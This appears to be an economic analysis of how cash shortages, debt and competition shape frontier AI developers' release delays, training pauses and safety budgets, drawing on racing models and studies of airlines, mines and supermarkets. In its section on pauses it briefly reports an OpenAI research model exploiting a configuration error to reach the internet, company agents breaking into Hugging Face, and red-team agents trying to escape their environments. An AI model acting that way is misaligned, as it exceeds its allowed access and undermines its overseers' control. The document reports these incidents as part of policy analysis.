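Anthropic has had public shareholders since November 2026. Ortutay (2026) writes in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the new pressure for profits will test the company's commitment to put humanity first. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. This legal status gives directors some room to hold back a profitable model. But it doesn't oblige Anthropic to do so, because the company has wide leeway in how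 it measures its benefit to society, according to experts Ortutay interviewed.

OpenAI is probably under the most pressure to deploy quickly, because it needs outside money to carry out its plans. Anthropic has far more cash, though its spending commitments assume years of rapid growth. Google and Meta compete just as hard but can cover the cost of a delayed model with their advertising income. Neoclouds have the weakest finances, but they don't release frontier models, and their tenants owe the same rent whichever model runs on the chips.

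### What a wait costs

At a 10 percent cost of capital, a typical gigawatt campus has capital charges of about $8.9 billion a year, or about $24 million a day. A wait of 60 to 90 days would cost $1.5 to $2.2 billion if the campus earned nothing during that time. That cost already includes the chips' loss of value, since the capital charges repay their purchase price.

But a campus can earn money during the wait, because the same chips can run the developer's existing models. The developer then loses only the extra revenue that the new model would have brought in:

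cost of waiting = (annual revenue with new model − annual revenue with old model) × days ÷ 365

Suppose the old model brings in $9.4 billion a year, enough for the campus to break even, and the new one would bring in 20 percent more. Delaying the new model by 60 to 90 days would then cost $0.3 to $0.5 billion in lost revenue, about a fifth of the capital charges over that period.

In *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate the cost of a different kind of delay, in which a new 100-megawatt datacenter in the United States starts operating late. A year's delay reduces the site's value by $543 million, or about 5.5 percent, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Ten such sites would lose $5.4 billion, or $15 million a day. This daily loss is smaller than the $24 million above because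 the owner of an unfinished datacenter usually hasn't received the chips yet, so a delay postpones much of the spending as well as the revenue.

The table compares these estimates for one gigawatt, scaling up the Carnegie figures tenfold.

| What happens during the wait | Cost of 60 days | Cost of 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Finished campus stands idle, counting capital charges | $1.5 billion | $2.2 billion |
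| Finished campus stands idle, counting lost sales at 2026 prices | About $4 billion | About $6 billion |
| New campus opens late | Not given | About $1.8 billion |
| Campus runs the old model, and the new one would earn 20% more | $0.3 billion | $0.5 billion |

The second row uses an estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues that a 100-megawatt site can bring in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. When computing is this scarce, an idle campus costs more than its capital charges. But scarcity also makes it easy to keep the campus busy with older models, so the last row is the best guide to the cost of holding back a model.

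Losing customers to a rival could cost more. If 5 percent of the campus's business moved to a rival during the wait and stayed for two years, the developer would lose another $0.9 billion. This loss depends on when rivals release their models, so even a company with plenty of cash may hurry to deploy.

A fast-growing company stands to lose more revenue by delaying a model. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If all of that growth came from new models, and every model had arrived six weeks later, its quarterly revenue would be about $2.5 billion lower for as long as growth continued at that pace. The actual loss is probably much smaller, because existing models also attract new customers.

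Debt can make even a short delay dangerous. The Carnegie estimates are for a company that pays for construction from its own cash flow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that borrowers often have to secure funding in advance, so interest builds up during a delay and can force them to renegotiate or abandon the deal. A developer whose loans had conditions like Iridium's subscriber targets could default because of a delay that would cost a richer company very little.

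### Models of racing and caution

The best-known model of this trade-off is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which newer work such as *Racing to Ruin* (2026) cites. In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its caution. The team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's caution, so the AI is safe if the winner chose full caution and disaster is certain if it chose none.

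Each team also has a degree of enmity toward its rivals. At an enmity of 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself. At 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. With two teams that know each other's capability, the leader's caution works out as:

caution = lead in capability ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 1. If the leader chose full caution, its rival could win with a caution level slightly below 0.8. The leader therefore cuts its own caution to 0.2, so the rival could overtake it only by giving up caution entirely and making disaster certain. The leader wins, with an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the leader would choose a caution level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall to 60 percent.

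Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that having more teams, or more enmity between them, can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. This is worrying for AI because companies publish their models' test scores and can try a rival's product the day it is released.

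Financial strain would act like enmity in this model. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second has an enmity close to 1. Google owns part of Anthropic, so it would share in Anthropic's success and has less reason to take risks to prevent it. The model is too simple to predict release dates, because it has one race with one winner, while companies release AI systems repeatedly and several can prosper at once.

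*To regulate or not* (2019) breaks the race into many rounds. Careful developers pay a cost in each round and move more slowly than careless ones, but only the careless developer bears the risk of an accident. A stripped-down example, which ignores the costs and earnings along the way, shows how much depends on the size of that risk. Suppose two developers compete for a prize of $100 billion, and skipping safety work brings a 20 percent chance of ruin:

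- If both are careful, each can expect $50 billion.
- If only one skips the work, it gets there first unless it is ruined, so it can expect $80 billion and its careful rival $20 billion.
- If both skip it, each can expect $40 billion.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by skipping the work whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither skipped it. If the chance of ruin were 60 percent, a developer whose rival did the work could expect only $40 billion from skipping it, so if both were doing the work, neither would have a reason to stop.

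*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race to artificial general intelligence is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that supporters of racing may overestimate the gains, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. This objection is strongest when an accident would hurt the company that caused it, because a company can still gain by hurrying if the harm falls mostly on other people.

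*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but also a growing personal risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Early habits, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind contributed to unsafe choices, along with attitudes to risk. The experiment is weak evidence of how company boards behave, but it suggests that a rival's launch can push a developer to move faster even when the developer's own finances haven't changed.

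The cost of capital also affects how much caution is worth. *Racing to Ruin* uses a standard formula in which a yearly profit of π is worth π ÷ (r + λ), where r is the discount rate and λ can stand for the yearly chance that a catastrophe ends the profit. Suppose a developer expects a profit of $10 billion a year and a 5 percent yearly chance of catastrophe. More testing would lower that chance to 3 percent but reduce profit by a tenth, because rivals would get ahead. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the extra testing raises the company's value from $66.7 billion to $69.2 billion. At 20 percent, it lowers the value from $40 billion to $39.1 billion. A company that must pay investors a higher return can therefore rationally test less than a rival facing the same risks.

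### Tests that companies cut short

Staff accounts provide some evidence of hurried testing. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to complete tests of GPT-4o in one week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to assess OpenAI's newest models, while one person who tested GPT-4 had been given six months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

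Both reports relied largely on unnamed sources, and a shorter test isn't necessarily a worse one if software now does much of the work. But they appeared in different newspapers nine months apart, and both describe pressure from competition and launch dates. Neither describes a lender or an unpaid bill forcing a release, so they are better evidence that competition rushes testing than that debt does.

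### Pauses under strain and in plenty

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one of OpenAI's research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

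OpenAI was under financial pressure when it paused training. It expected to burn an average of about $120 million in cash a day in 2026, and sales of AI debt were falling sharply that month. The pause is good evidence that a company short of cash will sometimes pause training, but weaker evidence that it will do so as a precaution, because OpenAI had just had an incident. OpenAI could also keep selling its existing products during the 11-day pause.

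OpenAI had responded to warning signs in August too. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations because the model was unusually good at hacking. It didn't offer a model of the same class for general use until June. Anthropic could easily afford to restrict access because it was growing very fast and made an operating profit that quarter.

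On November 30 Anthropic announced that it was postponing pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next models. It had planned to begin in November but will now wait until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improved the software that detects misuse, which delayed some launches.

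Anthropic announced the training delay 11 days after its shares began trading, in an offering that raised at least $81 billion. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Parekh notes that they had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before. One day's trading can't show why investors bought, but it counts against the idea that shareholders always punish a delay.

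Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may have cost Anthropic little money at first. Six weeks of capital charges come to about $1 billion per gigawatt, but Anthropic could use any chips it didn't need for pretraining to serve customers or to replace some of the computing power it had been renting on short notice. Any larger cost would come later, when rivals release models that Anthropic can't yet match.

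Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He gives no figures for these sacrifices, and he has an interest in describing the company this way. A month earlier, Anthropic had sounded less willing to act alone. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company described slowing down in its October share-offering filing as something the whole industry would have to do together. Anthropic's later delay is better evidence of its intentions than the filing, because it commits the company to something outsiders can check in January.

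Amodei also wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. The main drawback would be slower progress. The $1.5 to $2.2 billion calculated above is a poor estimate of the cost, because the wait wouldn't by itself stop a company from selling the model.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a published forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted would delay it by 37 days. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. But a company that waited 60 days while its rivals didn't could lose most of a few months' lead. This helps explain why Amodei wants a long wait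 for everyone but has imposed only a short one on Anthropic.

Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor whom Ortutay interviewed, thinks the real test of a public benefit company comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". Anthropic hasn't faced that test, because it held back when it had large cash reserves and more demand than it could easily serve. OpenAI has come closer, but its September pause was short and followed an incident. No company that needed the revenue to pay its bills has yet held back a finished model for months without an incident first.

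### When shortages slow developers down

A lack of chips or credit can also delay models. In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had run out of GPUs, so it released GPT-4.5 first to subscribers paying $200 a month and made other users wait. Shortages can slow training too. If a run needs one gigawatt for 100 days and the developer can get only 0.7 gigawatts, the run takes about 143 days.

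Tight credit has a slower effect because it delays the campuses where developers plan to train later models. If SB Energy can't raise the capital for its Ohio campus, for example, OpenAI will have to find other capacity or train smaller models. A severe credit squeeze could therefore slow the whole industry more than any voluntary pause so far, giving governments and outside researchers more time to prepare.

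A late chip delivery may not give a developer's own testers more time. If chips arrive three months late, training starts late, but the developer still has to repay its debts and meet its promises to investors on the original dates. By the time the model is ready, testing may be the only stage left to shorten.

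## Safety spending when money is short

A developer that needs cash can rush the tests before a release or cut safety work that no release depends on, such as research on problems that later models may have. Economists have measured how a shortage of money affects safety and quality in older industries, including airlines, factories and supermarkets. Their results give a rough idea of what to expect from AI companies, whose records are still too short for this kind of study.

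### Evidence from older industries

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared profits and accidents at 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose used each airline's operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) from the year before, so that the cost of an accident couldn't explain the low profit. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation in this sample) went with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average record of 1981–1986, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years, which counts against bad management being the cause of both losses and accidents.

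Most of the effect came from smaller airlines. For those with fewer than 75,000 departures a year, the same improvement in margin was associated with roughly 15 to 20 percent fewer accidents, while for the six largest it had no clear effect. The accident data are too sparse to prove that the groups differ, but reports of less serious incidents show the same contrast more clearly. Rose suggests this may be because regulators watch the largest airlines more closely and because those airlines can raise money more easily.

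Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched government injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 American companies. Their main comparison covers 7,918 workplaces that appear in the records more than once. When a company's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6 percent more injuries the next year. Injuries had no such link to debt that companies took on later, so the cost of the injuries probably didn't cause the borrowing.

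Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. A 2004 tax break let companies bring home foreign profits at a lower tax rate, the credit freeze of 2007 and 2008 hurt companies whose debts were coming due, and swings in oil prices changed how much cash oil producers had for their other businesses. In each case, injuries were lower when companies had more cash. The effect on injuries was between 8 and 12 percent for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow. The oil test covers only 19 companies, and the companies compared in the credit-freeze test already had different injury trends before the crisis, but any other explanation would have to account for the results of all three events.

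Debt can also lower the quality of a product. Matsa (2011), in *Running on Empty?*, used government price surveyors' records to measure how often supermarkets ran out of goods. Chains that borrowed heavily ran out 8 to 9 percent more often, according to Kellogg Insight's *Missing in Aisle 5*. After taking out several loans in 1986, Safeway cut its inventory by $75 million within two years. This saved $19 million a year, but Matsa estimates that it reduced long-run profits by about $68 million because some customers went elsewhere. Shoppers can see empty shelves, so debt can lead a company to make even cuts that its customers notice, perhaps just because the savings come before the losses.

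Lenders can add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became more dangerous after a company broke a loan covenant and its creditors gained more control. An AI developer with covenants like Iridium's could face the same demand for quick savings.

Other studies found no effect or the opposite effect. Earlier airline research reviewed by Rose found little correlation between finances and accidents, but it used short records, and airline accidents are so rare that a small sample can easily miss a real effect. Cohn and Wardlaw discuss a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe in which companies with more debt had fewer violations of federal workplace safety rules.

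BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's later research on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, which found that they were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. One possible reason is that managers are most tempted to make small savings when they are close to a target, though Madsen doubts that they consciously trade safety for profit. If AI companies behave the same way, a developer about to narrowly miss its forecast may be more likely to trim safety work than one in serious trouble.

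Most of these effects are modest, which suggests that a shortage of money usually reduces safety rather than eliminating it. This is less reassuring for AI, where the main worry is a rare and very large accident, because average injury rates are weak evidence of how a shortage of money affects that kind of risk.

### Why hidden risks get cut first

Filer and Golbe's result can be reconciled with Cohn and Wardlaw's, because Filer and Golbe used violations recorded by inspectors, while Cohn and Wardlaw used data on injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that a company short of money may cut safety in ways that raise the risk of injury without breaking a rule. For example, it could cut training but keep the guards on its machines. They also cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. Federal investigators partly blamed BP's decision to save money by not replacing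 a worn valve.

Rose points out that passengers, employees and insurers all have reasons to penalize an unsafe airline, but they can do so only if they know about the danger. An insurer that knows can make the airline pay for a distant risk this year by raising its premium, and a regulator can do the same with a fine.

When a company is short of cash, its willingness to pay to prevent a loss depends partly on how soon the loss would come. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on research that would prevent a $200 million loss in five years. At a 10 percent cost of capital, avoiding that loss is worth $124 million today, so the company pays for the research. If a cash shortage pushes its cost of capital to 20 percent, the same benefit is worth only $80 million and the company drops the project. Suppose the company can also spend $100 million on a safeguard that would prevent a $130 million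 fine next year. Avoiding the fine is worth $118 million at 10 percent and $108 million at 20 percent, so the company keeps the safeguard either way. If most of the $200 million loss would fall on other people, the company might not pay for the research even when it has plenty of cash.

Research on the dangers of future models is the easiest safety work for an AI company to cut, because its benefits are distant and uncertain and customers won't notice if it stops. Outside evaluation is also vulnerable to cuts, since it takes up staff time and may produce an embarrassing report. Protection against hackers and misuse is less likely to be cut, because business customers want it and a failure quickly becomes public.

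The effect on each type of work also depends on what is in short supply. The table gives a judgment of how each type would fare when chips are scarce but money is plentiful, and when chips are idle but money is short.

| Safety work | Chips scarce, money plentiful | Chips idle, money short |
|---|---|---|
| Research on future models | Loses computing time to products | Has computing time but may lose staff |
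| Large-scale tests of new models | Compete with paying customers for chips | Cheap to run, if testers remain |
| Outside evaluation | Continues, perhaps with little computing time | At risk when agreements come up for renewal |
| Security and misuse prevention | Mostly protected | Mostly protected, with pressure to automate |

### What AI developers spend

Anthropic estimates that safety work used about 6 percent of its computing for AI research and development in the week of July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research led by AI used about 12 percent. The estimates come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that developers report how they allocate computing so that the public can follow the pace of their work.

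The 6 percent figure excludes the computing that serves customers, so safety's share of Anthropic's total computing is smaller. If safety work took 6 percent of the $9.7 billion research computing bill for the first half of 2026, it cost almost $600 million in six months. This estimate excludes salaries and is rough, because one week in July may not be typical and Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. Data from a single week also can't show whether the share rises or falls with the company's finances.

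OpenAI's best-known recent figure measures the extra computing needed to monitor a particular job. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), the company said in August that its new safety monitoring adds about a fifth to computing needs, so a job that would otherwise need 100 chips now needs 120. This doesn't mean that OpenAI spends 20 percent of its computing on safety, or three times as much as Anthropic.

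The increase came while OpenAI was burning far more cash than it had planned, which is evidence against a simple link between financial strain and safety cuts. But it also came soon after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI announced stronger security and monitoring, along with more alignment research (work on making AI systems act as their developers intend). The break-in made a risk visible, so the increase shows little about how OpenAI would treat research on dangers that haven't yet caused trouble.

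None of these figures gives a developer's total safety budget in dollars or the number of people working on safety. Cohn and Wardlaw had the same problem with ordinary companies, which don't generally track what they spend on workplace safety. Economists can count injuries instead, but AI has no similar count of harms that would reveal a cut in safety spending a year later.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

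In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would study how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved those who remained to other work. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to the promised amount.

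OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between. Kahn's sources said managers routinely refused the team's requests. A later New Yorker investigation, summarized by Tech Brew, put the team's actual share at 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, but later described the promise as covering AI safety in general, not this team alone.

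The wording made the promise hard to enforce. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether the promise meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or very little until the fourth year. The 20 percent was also a share of the computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount wouldn't grow with the company. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, puts the growth of OpenAI's spending on computing at about threefold a year. At that rate, an amount equal to 20 percent of one year's spending is 0.7 percent of spending three years later, so OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while safety's share of its computing shrank to almost nothing.

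The team's influence inside the company also mattered. Most of Kahn's sources said getting chips became harder after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman returned within days. Another source said the problem had started earlier. Either way, the team had to persuade managers each quarter, and it lost its strongest advocate.

OpenAI wasn't short of money, since Microsoft had invested billions in it. It was short of chips, and the team had to compete for them with products and other research. The episode is therefore of little use for judging how a financial downturn affects safety work, but it is good evidence that a boom doesn't protect it. After the team closed, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. There are scientific arguments for that choice,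 but it also favored the safety work that produces results soonest.

### Donors with AI shares

Nonprofits and universities could continue some of the research that companies drop, but part of their funding also depends on the AI boom. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two major donors to AI safety work, were early investors in Anthropic, according to Longterm Wiki. Anthropic's employees are also likely to donate, since the company matches their gifts to charity, but probably only some of that money will go to AI safety.

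Suppose a research group has a budget of $10 million, $6 million of which comes from donors who hold half their wealth in AI shares. If those shares fall by 60 percent, the donors lose 30 percent of their wealth. If they also cut their giving by 30 percent, the group loses $1.8 million, or 18 percent of its budget. A donor can reduce this loss by selling shares during the boom or promising grants for several years. Academic groups are usually less exposed, because universities and government grants pay many of their salaries.

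Such money can disappear suddenly, as it did when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founders had financed the FTX Future Fund, which gave grants for AI safety among other causes, and the fund closed within days. FTX was an extreme case because its founder had committed fraud, and a fall in AI shares would probably leave most donors with plenty to give. Two prominent investors and one failed fund are also too few to establish how much of the field's income depends on AI wealth. But nonprofits that do depend on it will lose money in a downturn, just as companies lay off safety researchers who need new jobs. This dependence also gives some groups that criticize or evaluate Anthropic a financial connection to the company's success.

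### Could a downturn make AI safer?

A shortage of money could reduce the danger from AI even if it also reduces safety spending, because tight credit may slow the development of more capable models. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that industry insiders think the race for AI supremacy may be incompatible with safety. If they are right, a downturn that ended the race might reduce the danger more than the cuts to safety budgets increased it. But a downturn could instead make the remaining companies race more desperately.

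The best evidence that booms can be dangerous comes from a study of American mines. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used changes in world metal prices to study mine safety. When prices rose, injuries and violations of safety rules increased substantially, because time spent on safety meant giving up output that was now worth more. When a mine received extra cash without a higher price for its metal, injuries fell. A company can therefore become less safe when it is short of cash or when its product becomes more valuable. OpenAI's refusal to give the Superalignment team more chips resembles the second case.

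Weak demand would remove some of that pressure. Electricity makes up only about 5 percent of the yearly cost of a typical gigawatt campus, so once the owner has paid for the chips, running safety experiments on idle chips is cheap. But other researchers will want them too. Suppose a developer uses 50 units of computing for research, 3 of them for safety, and a fall in sales frees another 20. If it divides the new capacity in the old proportions, safety gets 1.2 units and other research gets 18.8. Safety's share of research computing rises only if the developer changes the proportions or has to pause other research.

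A company that cancels a large training run could also move its engineers to safety work, or it could dismiss them to save their salaries. The outcome depends more on whether the company can still pay them than on its supply of chips.

A crash might also strengthen regulators, because angry investors and voters tend to demand new rules. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, just after WorldCom revealed its accounting fraud. In response to the fraud, the law tightened the rules for company accounts and audits. An AI crash could similarly lead to better rules on guarantees and off-balance-sheet debt but none on dangerous models. A government trying to save jobs might even relax its demands on struggling developers.

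### Protections that could survive a downturn

A company can cut a budget more easily than it can escape a legal duty, but some legal duties are vague. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, for example, permits safety spending without setting a minimum. A trust with no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of its directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

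This structure makes it hard for outside shareholders to force safety cuts. It helps less if the founders decide that the company has to save money, and it doesn't bind lenders, whose power comes from their contracts. A law requiring particular tests would offer more protection, because a company couldn't legally drop them. The mining study suggests that penalties should grow with what a company gains by breaking the rules. If skipping a test adds $500 million in profit, a $50 million fine won't deter the company, even if the same fine worked when sales were weak.

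Outside evaluators can reveal hidden cuts to safety spending. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four groups that will examine the company's models and safeguards from inside: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams and have them track figures such as its allocation of computing. An evaluator who saw safety's share of computing fall from 6 percent to 3 percent could report it long before any harm occurred. Both programs are voluntary, though, and would be more likely to last through a downturn if the evaluators had long contracts and didn't depend on AI companies or AI investors for money.

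A ring-fenced budget, which a company can't spend on anything else, would avoid the quarterly bargaining that the Superalignment team lost. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project to set minimum shares of computing for customers and for transparent safety research. In Gan's model, a developer divides its computing among customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. Under most of the rules Gan tested, committing to a constant safety share before knowing how well safety research will work has little downside. The downside is larger when safety work also makes models more capable.

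Gan also compares where the extra computing could come from. Taking it from capability research, unlike taking it from customers, delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better models. In a scenario where development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, shifting computing from customers to safety early on cuts the chance to 51 percent, and in a milder scenario from 25 to 14 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. The model accounts for the services customers lose, but not for whether the developer can pay its bills. A company short of cash would be reluctant to take chips from paying customers, so the computing would more likely have to come from capability research.

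Another weakness of a fixed share is that it shrinks with the budget in a downturn. Suppose a developer spends $20 billion a year on research computing and reserves 6 percent, or $1.2 billion, for safety. If it halves its research budget, safety gets $0.6 billion. A minimum of $1 billion would prevent that, but if the research budget doubled to $40 billion, a fixed minimum alone would let safety's share fall to 2.5 percent. A promise to spend 6 percent or $1 billion, whichever is larger, would prevent both outcomes. The developer would still need enough cash to honor the promise, and in bankruptcy its creditors might stop the payments. They would find it much harder to reach money the developer had given to an independent fund during the boom.
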